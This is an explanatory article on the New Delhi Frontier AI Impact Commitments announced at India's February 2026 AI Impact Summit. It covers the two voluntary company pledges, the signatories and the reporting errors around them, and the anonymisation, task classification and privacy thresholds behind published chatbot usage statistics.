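# The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

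## What was announced in New Delhi, and the summit it came from

On 19 February 2026, the fourth day of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They are two voluntary promises by leading Indian and foreign developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Under Commitment 1, the companies promise to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI systems, to inform policy on jobs, skills and the economy. Under Commitment 2, they agree to improve how they test their models in languages and cultures that existing tests mostly leave out, especially those of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania).

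Vaishnaw spoke just after President Emmanuel Macron of France had finished his address. He took under four minutes, by the timing in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), an automatic transcript with a summary. He asked for the commitments to be shown on the screen, read them out and called twelve company leaders to the stage by first name only, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Prime Minister Narendra Modi joined them last.

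In that transcript, Vaishnaw speaks of two commitments but then counts to four. His third and fourth only repeat parts of the second, but the summary on the same page lists four areas of focus as a result. There are only two commitments, and the OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0*, a questionnaire in which organisations publish how they manage AI risks, cites them by number and quotes the official text. The transcription software also got the names of the Indian participants wrong, so the summary lists BharatGen, a developer of AI models, as a man called Bharat Jain. The Indian news agency IANS gives the correct names in *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026): Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. The moderator who introduced Vaishnaw left the word "Impact" out of the commitments' title, as did some reporters.

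### Frontier companies and voluntary promises

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, translate a poem and write software, whereas older AI systems each did one job. A frontier AI company trains such a model itself, so a firm that only builds apps on another company's model does not count. Few organisations can afford the training because it takes enormous computing power. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

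In New Delhi the word "frontier" covered more than that, and it fits the big foreign signatories better than the Indian ones. Sarvam, an Indian company that signed alongside Google and OpenAI, launched a model at the summit with 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and support for 22 Indian languages, according to *The Big Picture* (2026) by the consultancy The Asia Group. That is a substantial piece of work, but India has not been a leader in large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out in *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a "Global AI Commons"*.

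A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking it. Signatories still have reason to keep their word, because they want to protect their reputation, keep the goodwill of governments they hope to do business with, and avoid the embarrassment of having no progress to report at the next summit.

A government might seek voluntary commitments partly because a statute takes years and applies only within its borders, while the companies with the largest models are mostly American. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that the US "totally reject[s]" global governance of AI. The think tank Brookings, which quotes the speech in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), nevertheless saw signs that Washington might accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. A promise was probably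 the most that India could get from these companies in February 2026.

A further reason for Commitment 1 is that AI companies store what people type into their chatbots, and national statistics offices have no comparable view of it. A statistics office can survey workers about whether they use AI, but it cannot see the tasks themselves. Without a law that compels disclosure, officials who want that information have to ask the companies for it.

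Some people also hope that nonbinding promises will later become binding. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan he wanted the commitments to begin a process leading to binding international agreements.

An earlier pledge offers some evidence of how far companies keep such promises. In May 2024, at the summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols for evaluating their models for severe risks and reducing those risks. Four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy, compared with twenty signatories. Some companies had begun publishing such protocols in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the pledge does not account for all twelve.

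### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, trace how the summits' focus shifted. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused mainly on the existential risks of frontier AI, and several governments went on to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test models. The Seoul summit, in May 2024, still focused on safety and worked to link those institutes in a network and get pledges from companies. Paris, in February 2025, turned to public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. New Delhi was mainly about spreading the use of AI and using it for development, and India was the first Global South country to host. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The Asia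 Group gives that summit as the deadline for signatories to publish their first insights under Commitment 1.

The summits have changed in format as well as subject. Bletchley Park was a closed meeting, whereas India let the public in. The Indian government counted about 600,000 people between 16 and 21 February, with delegations from more than 100 countries (Digital India, *Archive Press Releases*), while Brookings put attendance at 300,000. The Brookings commentators, who attended, thought it was more of a trade show than a policy conference. Vaishnaw said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India within two years. The commitments were a small part of a very commercial week, and many of the executives he called on stage had come to open offices, find partners and win customers.

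The companies' promises shifted in the same way. In Seoul the companies promised to deal with severe risks from their own models, while in New Delhi they promised to report who uses the models for what and to check that the models work for people who do not speak English. Neither New Delhi promise addresses the dangers that were the focus of the Bletchley Park summit, and some safety advocates immediately criticised the omission.

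### The commitments are not the New Delhi Declaration

The summit also produced the New Delhi Declaration, which is easily confused with the commitments because of its similar name. Companies made the commitments, while states and international organisations endorsed the declaration, whose official title is the AI Impact Summit Declaration. The Indian government's list of outcomes, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, shows the two as separate entries among twelve, which also include papers on child safety, climate and the sharing of AI resources.

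India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the full declaration, which covers seven subjects that the organisers called chakras, or pillars: AI resources, economic growth and social good, security and trust, science, social empowerment, human capital, and efficiency. Its language is mild; the endorsers "recognize" the importance of things and "take note" of initiatives, nearly all of them described as "voluntary". Under human capital, for example, they take note of guiding principles for reskilling workers and a playbook on workforce development. The declaration does not mention the companies' commitments, though the passage on security refers to "industry-led voluntary measures".

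The declaration and the commitments are both non-binding, and they apply to different parties. A government that endorsed the declaration has not promised usage statistics, and a company that signed the commitments has not taken on anything from the seven pillars.

Reports also disagree about how many endorsed the declaration, because governments kept joining. The count was 88 on 21 February and 91 by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The latest official figure is 92, which had been reached by 12 March 2026, when Brookings counted the United States and 91 others. The ministry's list consists of 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. An older list of 89 names, in the Embassy of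 India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lacks Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which makes Colombia the last to join. One essay in the Carnegie India collection counts the European Union and the fund twice, by adding them to a total of 92 countries.

The list of endorsers is strikingly broad compared with the one from Paris, where fifty-seven states endorsed the closing statement but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did China and Russia. India's diplomacy deserves some credit for that, but the soft wording also helped. The Asia Group argued that non-binding frameworks made it easier for very different countries to take part, and it is hard to find a sentence in the declaration that would require a government to give anything up.

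BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, adopted another "New Delhi Declaration" at a summit in the same city on 12 and 13 September 2026. It covers terrorism and trade as well as AI, as the headline of Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026) indicates, and is unrelated to the companies' promises.

### Why India wanted usage data and language tests

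India officially recognises 22 languages, and its government wants AI in public services to work across all of them. Brookings describes India's strategy as building on its existing digital public infrastructure, the shared systems through which the state delivers services online, without trying to produce every layer of the technology at home. That plan relies on models that others have trained. A ministry that wants to offer a chatbot to farmers who speak Marathi or Tamil needs to know how good the model is in those languages, and it can't infer that from a high score on an English test.

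The problem extends well beyond India. Language models do not work equally well across the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and the usual tests miss much of the difference, according to Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all*. The article calls the New Delhi promise on multilingual testing the first of its kind and credits years of work by language-technology researchers, civil society groups and academics. The Indian government provided a venue and signatories for an idea that already existed.

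India already had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, more than any country except the United States. Altman gave the figure in a Times of India article shortly before the summit, and The Decoder reported it along with Anthropic's statement that India was also the second-largest market for its chatbot, Claude. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic did not say how many Indians use Claude. A large number of users also does not necessarily bring in much revenue. OpenAI introduced a subscription in India for less than $5 and later made it free for a year.

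Even so, 100 million people a week is a lot of activity for a government to know so little about. India supplies a large share of the users but few of the leading models, so foreign companies hold the best evidence on how Indians work with AI. Jibu Elias, an AI governance expert who has worked with the Indian government, complained to the Financial Times before the summit that "a handful of firms and states" control frontier AI. Commitment 1 doesn't loosen that control, but it could give outsiders a partial view of how people use the technology.

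India most wants to learn how AI is affecting jobs. Its information technology industry, which includes Infosys, Wipro and Tata Consultancy Services, is worth about $300 billion and sells programming and office services, the kind of work that language models do well. Vaishnaw presented the usage statistics as an aid to "evidence-based policymaking on jobs, skills, and economic transformation", and IANS adds productivity to the list. Planning a reskilling programme requires predicting which tasks people will still be paid for in a few years. Figures on the tasks workers already give to AI would be better than guessing, but they would not settle the question, because the same chatbot use could help a worker do more or lead to the loss of the job.

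Vaishnaw also had an openly diplomatic purpose. He said the initiative put India "at the forefront of building a global south-led perspective on AI governance". Language and employment suit that ambition well because governments from Nairobi to Jakarta share both concerns, and a country can discuss them without having its own frontier model.

The companies had their own reasons to agree to the commitments. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru around the time of the summit and had begun improving its models in ten widely spoken Indian languages six months earlier. For a company looking to serve many Indian customers, better testing in Hindi or Tamil is ordinary product work, so some of the work under Commitment 2 would probably have happened anyway.

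## What the commitments say and who signed them

The official text is one of the twelve documents on the summit's outcomes page. The quotations below come from the OECD, which reproduces the central passage of each commitment in the notes to its questionnaire and refers readers to IndiaAI's page for the full text. The headings and stated aims come from news reports that closely follow the ministry's announcement.

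Both commitments apply to "participating organisations". The OECD introduces each quotation with its own phrase, "calls on participating organisations to", and starts quoting at the verb that follows. The quotations therefore don't show whether the signatories say they "will" do these things or use weaker wording, such as "aim to". The difference is small because no court enforces the promise, but a company accused of breaking it might cite the wording in its defence.

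### Commitment 1: publishing usage statistics

Under the heading "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", signatories commit to "publish statistical insights derived from anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data". Usage data records what people do with a company's products, mainly what they type into a chatbot and what they get back.

Suppose an accounts clerk in Pune asks a chatbot to repair a formula in a payroll spreadsheet. The company anonymises the conversation by removing whatever identifies the clerk, such as a name, an account number or an employer. That is weak protection by itself, because the spreadsheet may contain colleagues' salaries, and someone who knows the office might recognise it. So the company also aggregates the conversation, combining it with many others and releasing only totals or shares. If 12,000 of 400,000 Indian conversations were about spreadsheets,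 the company could report that share as 3% without revealing anything about the clerk.

"Taxonomized" means that the company sorts conversations into a fixed list of tasks or occupations, so that a clerk's request counts towards bookkeeping, for example. This makes the figures useful for employment policy, because officials can compare them with their own employment figures. A bare total, such as the 100 million Indians who use ChatGPT each week, is already anonymous and aggregated, but it does not help anyone studying jobs.

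However, the quoted passage does not specify a list. If one company files the clerk's request under bookkeeping and another under software help, nobody can safely add their numbers together.

The companies also keep the underlying data and decide which statistics to draw from it. This helps protect users' privacy, but it prevents outsiders from checking the figures. Either a long quarterly table of tasks by country or a single worldwide chart would count as a "statistical insight".

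Signatories can publish "either directly or through contributions to international efforts", that is, in a report under the company's own name or by giving figures to a joint project. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) calls these efforts "international collaborations". The quoted passage doesn't name a project, and neither does the OECD questionnaire's question about whether companies contribute to international cooperation.

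Pooling figures from several companies lets an organisation apply one task list to all of them and account for the possibility that programmers favour one chatbot and students another. But readers of a combined report may be unable to tell what each company contributed, so a signatory could supply very little and still cite the report as evidence that it kept its commitment.

According to the OECD's note, the purpose is to understand global AI adoption "for economic purposes". The question attached to that note is more demanding because it mentions occupations and tasks "by region, sector and country". India needs that kind of breakdown to plan training for its own workers. The quoted wording of the commitment does not include it, so on that wording alone, a company could keep its promise by publishing only worldwide shares.

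### Commitment 2: testing in more languages and settings

The OECD quotes two undertakings from the second heading, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". Signatories are to "evaluate multilingual capabilities" on a "subset" of languages and cultural settings. Where a language or culture is under-represented, they are also to work with "local ecosystems" on the "development and application" of tests.

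Cultural context includes more than language. If a farmer in Tamil Nadu asks in Tamil how to claim on crop insurance, a model might reply in faultless Tamil but describe a scheme that exists only in the United States. That answer would pass a test of the model's Tamil, but it should fail a contextual evaluation, which measures whether an answer is useful to someone in that place.

The word "subset" is there partly because no company can test a model in 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages. A company that tested in 15 would therefore match current practice.

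But the quoted passage sets no minimum number of languages and lets the company choose them. A developer that tested only in French and Spanish would have evaluated a subset. One that chose Hindi and Bengali would have left out 20 of India's 22 official languages. Companies have an incentive to pick languages with many paying customers, or those in which their models already do well.

The promise to work with local ecosystems partly corrects this, because it applies specifically to under-represented languages. "Local ecosystem" is a vague term. The OECD's examples are national AI institutes and language-specific evaluation consortia. IANS adds governments and says the partners will develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise. A university department or a charity that employs native speakers would presumably count too.

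"Development and application" covers both writing a test and running it. A company that machine-translated an English test and ran it alone would not be collaborating. But the quoted wording doesn't specify a number of partners or a budget, so one small project might be enough.

The passages from Commitment 2 do not include the verb "publish", which is central to Commitment 1. Under those passages, a company could test its model in Marathi, get a poor result and keep it private, with no duty to improve the model. IANS reports that the effort "will improve AI performance for diverse populations", but that depends on how companies respond to their scores.

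Signatories can also choose how they test. The ministry's announcement, as IANS relays it, preserves "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". Some flexibility makes sense because a voice assistant for farmers and a model that writes software need different tests, and many languages have no established test to prescribe. But two companies' scores in Tamil may not be comparable, and each company can choose the test on which it scores best.

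Readers have disagreed about how much the commitments require. Tech Policy Press saw "a clear, albeit nonbinding, requirement" that developers test their models in several languages, and warned against treating it as a formality. The Frontier Model Forum described the commitments in much weaker terms, saying they "recognize the need" for stronger multilingual capabilities and new evaluations. The passage that the OECD quotes uses the verb "evaluate", which is firmer than recognising a need. Tech Policy Press therefore has the better reading, although "clear" overstates it, because a company can keep the promise by testing in two languages of its own choosing.

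### Numbers, deadlines and measurable outcomes

The passages in the OECD's notes contain no number, named language, minimum score or date, and neither do the accounts by IANS and Kumar, which follow the announcement closely. The full document seems unlikely to set a minimum standard, because the people who summarised it on the day would all have left out its most newsworthy detail.

The quoted passages set no targets for outcomes and give no starting figures from which to measure progress. The companies' actions are measurable up to a point, since anyone can check whether Google has published usage statistics. An outcome would be a change that followed from those actions, such as a model making half as many mistakes in Marathi as it did a year earlier, or a labour ministry redesigning a training course because of the statistics. Before the event, the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's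 press office, described the whole summit as a platform for "shaping AI into measurable outcomes across economies", but that description fits the commitments poorly.

Even the actions require little of some signatories. Microsoft was already publishing figures on AI adoption when it joined. Two days before the announcement, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, 2026) cited the company's latest AI Diffusion Report, which found that AI usage in the Global North was roughly twice that in the Global South.

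The only reported deadline, "by the next AI Summit" in Geneva, comes from The Asia Group. The OECD's quotation from Commitment 1 does not include it, and neither IANS nor Kumar mentions a deadline.

The deadline is probably in the text, although the only source for it is a summary by one consultancy, The Asia Group. Its staff may have worked from the full document, or from a briefing by someone who had it, because they also describe a promise to develop "richer measures of AI diffusion across the global economy" that the other accounts don't mention. A deadline would also follow the precedent of the 2024 Seoul safety commitments, whose signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

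If the deadline is real, it covers only the usage statistics. The Asia Group's summary gives no date for the language tests, so a signatory could arrive in Geneva without having run any and still not have missed a deadline. The summary also leaves unclear whether companies must publish again after Geneva. Repeat publication matters a good deal for labour policy, because a single set of figures cannot show whether people are handing over more of a given task to AI from one year to the next.

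### The eleven known signatories

The ministry's announcement, as carried by IANS, names the four Indian participants and calls the rest "global frontier AI firms". The foreign names come from other sources. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine signatories, five of them foreign. The Asia Group, a consultancy, has the longest list, with eleven. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), from the consultancy DGA Group, gives four examples.

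| Signatory | Home country | Named as a participant by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | The Asia Group, Telecom Live, DGA Group |
| Google | United States | The Asia Group, Telecom Live, DGA Group |
| OpenAI | United States | The Asia Group, Telecom Live, DGA Group |
| Meta | United States | The Asia Group, Telecom Live |
| Microsoft | United States | The Asia Group, Telecom Live |
| Amazon | United States | The Asia Group |
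| Cohere | Canada | The Asia Group |
| Sarvam | India | IANS, The Asia Group, Telecom Live, DGA Group |
| BharatGen | India | IANS, The Asia Group, Telecom Live |
| Gnani.ai | India | IANS, The Asia Group, Telecom Live |
| Soket | India | IANS, The Asia Group, Telecom Live |

The evidence for nine of the eleven is solid. The Asia Group is the only source for Amazon and Cohere. The ceremony offers some indirect support for them, because Vaishnaw called more foreign executives to the stage than the other five foreign companies account for.

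"Signatory" may be too strong a word for the companies. Telecom Live and DGA Group write that they signed the commitments, whereas The Asia Group writes that they "announced" and "endorsed" them. Digital Watch's transcript records no signing.

### The twelfth name

Vaishnaw called twelve people, while The Asia Group names eleven companies. The transcript gives the first names as Sundar, Sam, Dario, Brad, Alexander, Joel, David, Andrew, Pratyush, Ganesh, Abhishek and Bharat. The first three are the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Asianet Newsable identifies Alexander as Alexandr Wang of Meta. Brad is almost certainly Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who was in New Delhi with a large investment to announce.

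That leaves seven people for six companies. Vaishnaw seems to have called the foreign guests before the Indian ones, and there were four Indian participants, so the last four names (Pratyush, Ganesh, Abhishek and Bharat) may be theirs. If so, Joel, David and Andrew came from Amazon, Cohere and one other foreign organisation, though two of the three may have come from the same company. The spellings don't help much, because the software that turned Gnani into "Jani" may have got people's names wrong too.

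The Asia Group's list has twelve entries because it names Anthropic twice, once at the start and again after OpenAI. Someone may have typed "Anthropic" in place of another company's name. Or the repetition may simply be a slip in a list that starts with "including" and was not presented as complete. The public accounts do not show which organisation the twelfth person represented.

Press counts of the people on stage don't necessarily point to a thirteenth company. O'Brien (2026), in *How Modi’s AI handholding moment backfired*, counted 13 tech leaders, but Bloomberg Law's *Altman-Amodei Hand-Holding Snub Goes Viral at India AI Event* (2026) describes Modi posing with "13 other business and political leaders". Twelve executives and Vaishnaw would make thirteen, although neither report names everyone in the line.

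### Who is missing

All seven foreign companies in the table had also signed the Seoul safety commitments, so New Delhi added no new foreign developer unless the twelfth participant was one. Nine of Seoul's sixteen original signatories are missing from the New Delhi list, including Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu, IBM, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. At most one of the nine could be the twelfth participant.

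Mistral's absence is a little surprising, given that Vaishnaw announced the commitments minutes after the French president spoke. The lists also include no Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, even though China endorsed the summit's declaration. The companies have not explained why they didn't sign, and India may not have asked all of them.

The list of signatories is also narrow for an initiative that Vaishnaw presented as a Global South perspective. The foreign signatories are all North American, so India is the only Global South country with a company on the list. Developers in Kenya or Brazil could still benefit from Commitment 2 as local partners, but they had no visible part in making it.

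The gaps matter more for Commitment 1 than for Commitment 2. If Google tests its model in Swahili, the test is useful whatever xAI does. But a labour ministry reading the usage statistics under Commitment 1 wants to know what workers do with AI in general, and the signatories can count only what happens on their own services. Someone who uses Mistral's or DeepSeek's chatbot at work will not appear in the figures. If the people who choose those services do different work from the people who choose ChatGPT or Claude, the published shares will give a skewed picture of AI use in the country, however carefully each company counts.

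No developer appears to have joined since February 2026, whereas the Seoul commitments and the New Delhi Declaration both gained names after their launch.

### Mistakes in the early reports

The third commitment in Vaishnaw's speech, on real-world use cases, comes from Commitment 2, which IANS describes using the phrase "real-world use cases". His fourth, on the Global South, comes from the commitments as a whole, which IANS says were made with the Global South particularly in mind.

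Agency reporters working from the speech got company names wrong, as the transcription software did. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* has "Bharatjan" for BharatGen and "Yani" for Gnani. A reader who searched for those spellings would find nothing, and one who combined several reports might overcount the Indian firms that took part.

No country is a party to the commitments; governments endorsed the declaration. At least one newspaper wrote that nations had agreed to the commitments, an easy mistake to make because the ministry's announcement describes companies working with governments on language tests. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) distinguishes the two documents but gets smaller points wrong. It says the companies will "work together" to produce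 evidence on jobs, although each may publish alone. It also places the "diverse populations" who should benefit from better testing "within India", whereas IANS gives no such limit and goes on to mention global access to AI.

Kumar's article contains a subtler error about flexibility. It describes the companies as developing "flexible tools and benchmarks", which implies that the tests themselves will be adaptable. According to the ministry's announcement, the companies have the flexibility to choose whatever tools and methods they like, which limits what they have promised.

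DGA Group observed that AI safety was not a core theme of the summit, and it treated the commitments as part of India's attempt to widen what people mean by AI governance. That description is more accurate than the heading Fortune (2026) used for its account, "A pair of safety commitments". Testing a medical chatbot in Hindi does relate to safety in the everyday sense, since a mistranslated dose can hurt somebody, but readers who knew the Seoul commitments would have expected something quite different under that heading.

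## How private conversations are turned into publishable usage statistics

Commitment 1 asks for anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized figures and leaves the method to each company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their methods in enough detail to trace how a conversation becomes part of a published table. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's system of the same name, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. The system supplies the figures for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that Chatterji and colleagues published in September 2025, describes OpenAI's method.

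The conversations are too private and far too numerous for staff to read, so both companies use a language model to read them.

### From the chat window to a task label

The first step is to sample conversations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first Economic Index paper, sorted one million conversations from a single week in December 2024 by task. Later reports also used seven-day samples until June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling some conversations every day. A one-week sample can mislead because usage changes over the year. In the new data, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from India's sowing season would probably contain more questions about seed than one from a quieter month. Chatterji and colleagues avoided this problem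 by drawing their sample of about 1.1 million conversations from a period of more than a year.

Next, the software removes personal details. Suppose a farmer near Nashik tells Claude that his onions have purple blotch, and mentions his name, his village and a loan he can't repay. In Clio, a model writes a short summary of the conversation, under instructions to leave out anything private. The summary should be something like "asks how to treat a fungal disease in onions". OpenAI filters personal details out of each message before a classifier labels it.

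Clio can derive categories from the summaries themselves. The software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then uses the embeddings to sort the summaries into groups. A model writes a title and description for each group, and a further check deletes any group whose description still contains private information. This method can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. However, it is a poor basis for comparing countries or years because two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

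For figures on jobs, Anthropic uses a fixed list instead. O*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor, describes American occupations as sets of tasks, such as preparing lesson plans or answering customers' questions about prices. It contains nearly 20,000 tasks, too many for the model to process at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged them as a tree with 12 broad branches and 474 narrower ones. The model first checks whether a conversation could involve an occupational task. If so, it picks a broad branch, then a narrower one, then a single task. The researchers also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and got similar results. OpenAI's classifiers also use O*NET, but they choose from 332 broader work activities, which makes each choice easier but less detailed.

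The software then adds up the conversations about each task and assigns the totals to occupations. When several occupations share a task, it splits the total equally among them, so 90 conversations about a task shared by three occupations count as 30 for each, regardless of the users' actual occupations. For tables by country, Anthropic locates users by their IP addresses. It then leaves out categories that are too small and publishes the rest.

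The OECD's questionnaire also covers usage by sector, which O*NET task labels don't show. A bookkeeping request gets the same label whether it comes from a bank, a hospital or a farm cooperative.

### How often the labels are wrong

Handa and colleagues checked 150 labelled conversations by hand. They found the label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the broadest level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% for the exact O*NET task, so about one conversation in seven was given the wrong task. Because the sample was small, the true figure for exact tasks could plausibly be between 80% and 91%. The reviewers read only conversations on which users had sent feedback, since Anthropic's privacy policy allows staff to look at those, and these users may not be typical.

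Clio did better on easier questions. According to Tamkin and colleagues, reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Half of those summaries described conversations that safety software had flagged as potentially harmful, and the figure for ordinary conversations was 93%. Errors usually occurred when a summary left out some of the subjects covered in a long conversation. The reviewers also checked 183 groups of conversations and found that about 3% of the conversations in each did not clearly belong there. In a separate test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time and was similarly accurate across languages.

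To check OpenAI's classifiers without reading its users' messages, Chatterji and colleagues had people label conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared their labels with those from the classifiers. Agreement was high on whether a message concerned work, lower on its topic and poor on whether the user seemed satisfied.

WildChat is an imperfect testing ground. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups ask their own questions of its usage data, but had them test the questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because people use chatbots more casually in WildChat, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). OpenAI's checks could be too optimistic for the same reason. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can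 read the underlying conversations. In one of the three studies, Anthropic withheld every answer to one question because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

The newer measures are harder to verify. In January 2026, Anthropic began reporting how complex each task was and how successful Claude had been at it, and it gets both measures by asking Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The 2024 accuracy figures apply to topics, and Anthropic warns researchers not to cite them to support judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings. It also estimates that about 10% of conversations cover more than one topic, although each goes into only one group.

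### Why removing names is not enough

A conversation without names can still point to one person, as with the payroll spreadsheet in Pune. Even a stranger can identify someone by matching a combination of seemingly harmless details, such as an age, a job and a town, with a news report or social media profile.

Anthropic takes its standard for anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. Deleting names does not by itself meet any of the standard's three requirements. No combination of attributes in the data should be unique to one person, nobody should be able to match the data to information held elsewhere about the same person, and nobody should be able to draw a specific conclusion about an individual from the data.

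Companies therefore add an aggregation threshold, the minimum size a category must reach before they publish it. This protects people whose use is so unusual that a published figure would describe only them. Handa and colleagues required at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. The number of accounts matters because one person might ask about the same illness 15 times. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for its January 2026 release also sets minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within a country, although the raw files include smaller places.

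Thresholds do not prevent every disclosure. If everyone in a category belongs to the same small congregation, a figure about the category reveals something about that congregation. Readers can also work out some missing numbers by subtraction. In Anthropic's raw data for one week of February 2026, Andorra accounts for 74 of a million conversations, of which 42 were for work and 31 were personal, leaving one. The only other named purpose is coursework, so the remaining conversation was either coursework or something the software could not classify. This identifies nobody, and Anthropic does not treat such a deduction as a privacy harm unless it exposes a person, a small group or an organisation.

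Before Anthropic released the results of the three outside studies, it also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified no one, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group in future studies. That should improve privacy, but doing the same in its country tables would give readers even less information about small countries.

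### Fourteen questions about crops

A threshold can hide real usage. In a hypothetical sample of 100,000 conversations, if 7% come from India, that is 7,000 conversations. If 0.2% of those concern crop advice, that leaves 14. With a threshold of 15, the company would delete the category, and the published table would not show that anyone in India asked about crops.

Because this category is so close to the threshold, random variation would lift the count to 15 or more in about 43% of samples this size, even if the true share stayed at 0.2%. Crop advice could appear in one year's table and be missing from the next, and an official might easily mistake that for a trend.

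The same arithmetic limits everything else India can learn from the sample. Its 7,000 conversations can fill at most 466 categories of 15 conversations each, while O*NET has 19,530 tasks. To appear, a task must make up a share of the country's conversations of at least 15 divided by their total number, which is 0.21% for India here.

The limit is much higher for smaller countries. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, the United Arab Emirates has 4,704 conversations, and some of its published tasks have exactly 15, or 0.32% of the country's total. Andorra has 74 conversations and no published tasks. A task would have to make up a fifth of the country's use to qualify.

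Applying the same threshold to every country excludes more of the data from countries with fewer users. The published statistics include a long list of tasks for the United States but may include none for a small African country, whose labour ministry probably has fewer surveys of its own to fall back on. Rarer uses are also excluded, even in a country as large as India. Commitment 1 is meant to inform policy in these places, but the privacy rules it depends on make that harder.

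Clearing the threshold would not make the crop figure accurate either. Suppose the model labels 12 of the 14 crop conversations correctly but also files one in every thousand of India's other conversations under crops, adding seven false cases. The company would then publish a count of 19, and more than a third of those conversations would have nothing to do with farming. An error rate that would hardly affect a large category such as software development can make the count for a small one very inaccurate.

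### What differential privacy would add

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. To achieve it, a company adds random noise to its figures. Formally, a randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person's data, and for any set S of possible results:

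Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Differential privacy keeps the chance of publishing any given result nearly the same whether or not a particular person's conversations are in the data. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two chances can differ. At ε = 0.1 they can differ by at most about 11%, while at ε = 1 one can be up to 2.7 times the other. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. Unlike the protection from a threshold, this guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows.

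If each person contributes at most one conversation, the usual noise added to a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 divided by ε. At ε = 1, the 14 crop conversations might appear in the table as 13 or 16, which is far more useful than a blank. At ε = 0.1, the noise is typically as large as the count, so the figure is too noisy to be useful. Repeated publication also weakens the privacy guarantee. Two releases about the same people at ε = 1 add up to ε = 2, so a company that publishes monthly must add more noise to each release or accept less privacy over the year.

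Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio's rich written descriptions made such a guarantee difficult to give. That explanation is fair for groups whose titles a model writes after reading summaries of people's conversations, but much less convincing for O*NET tables, where the US government wrote the task descriptions and only the counts come from users. A company could add noise to those counts and publish small categories that it now deletes.

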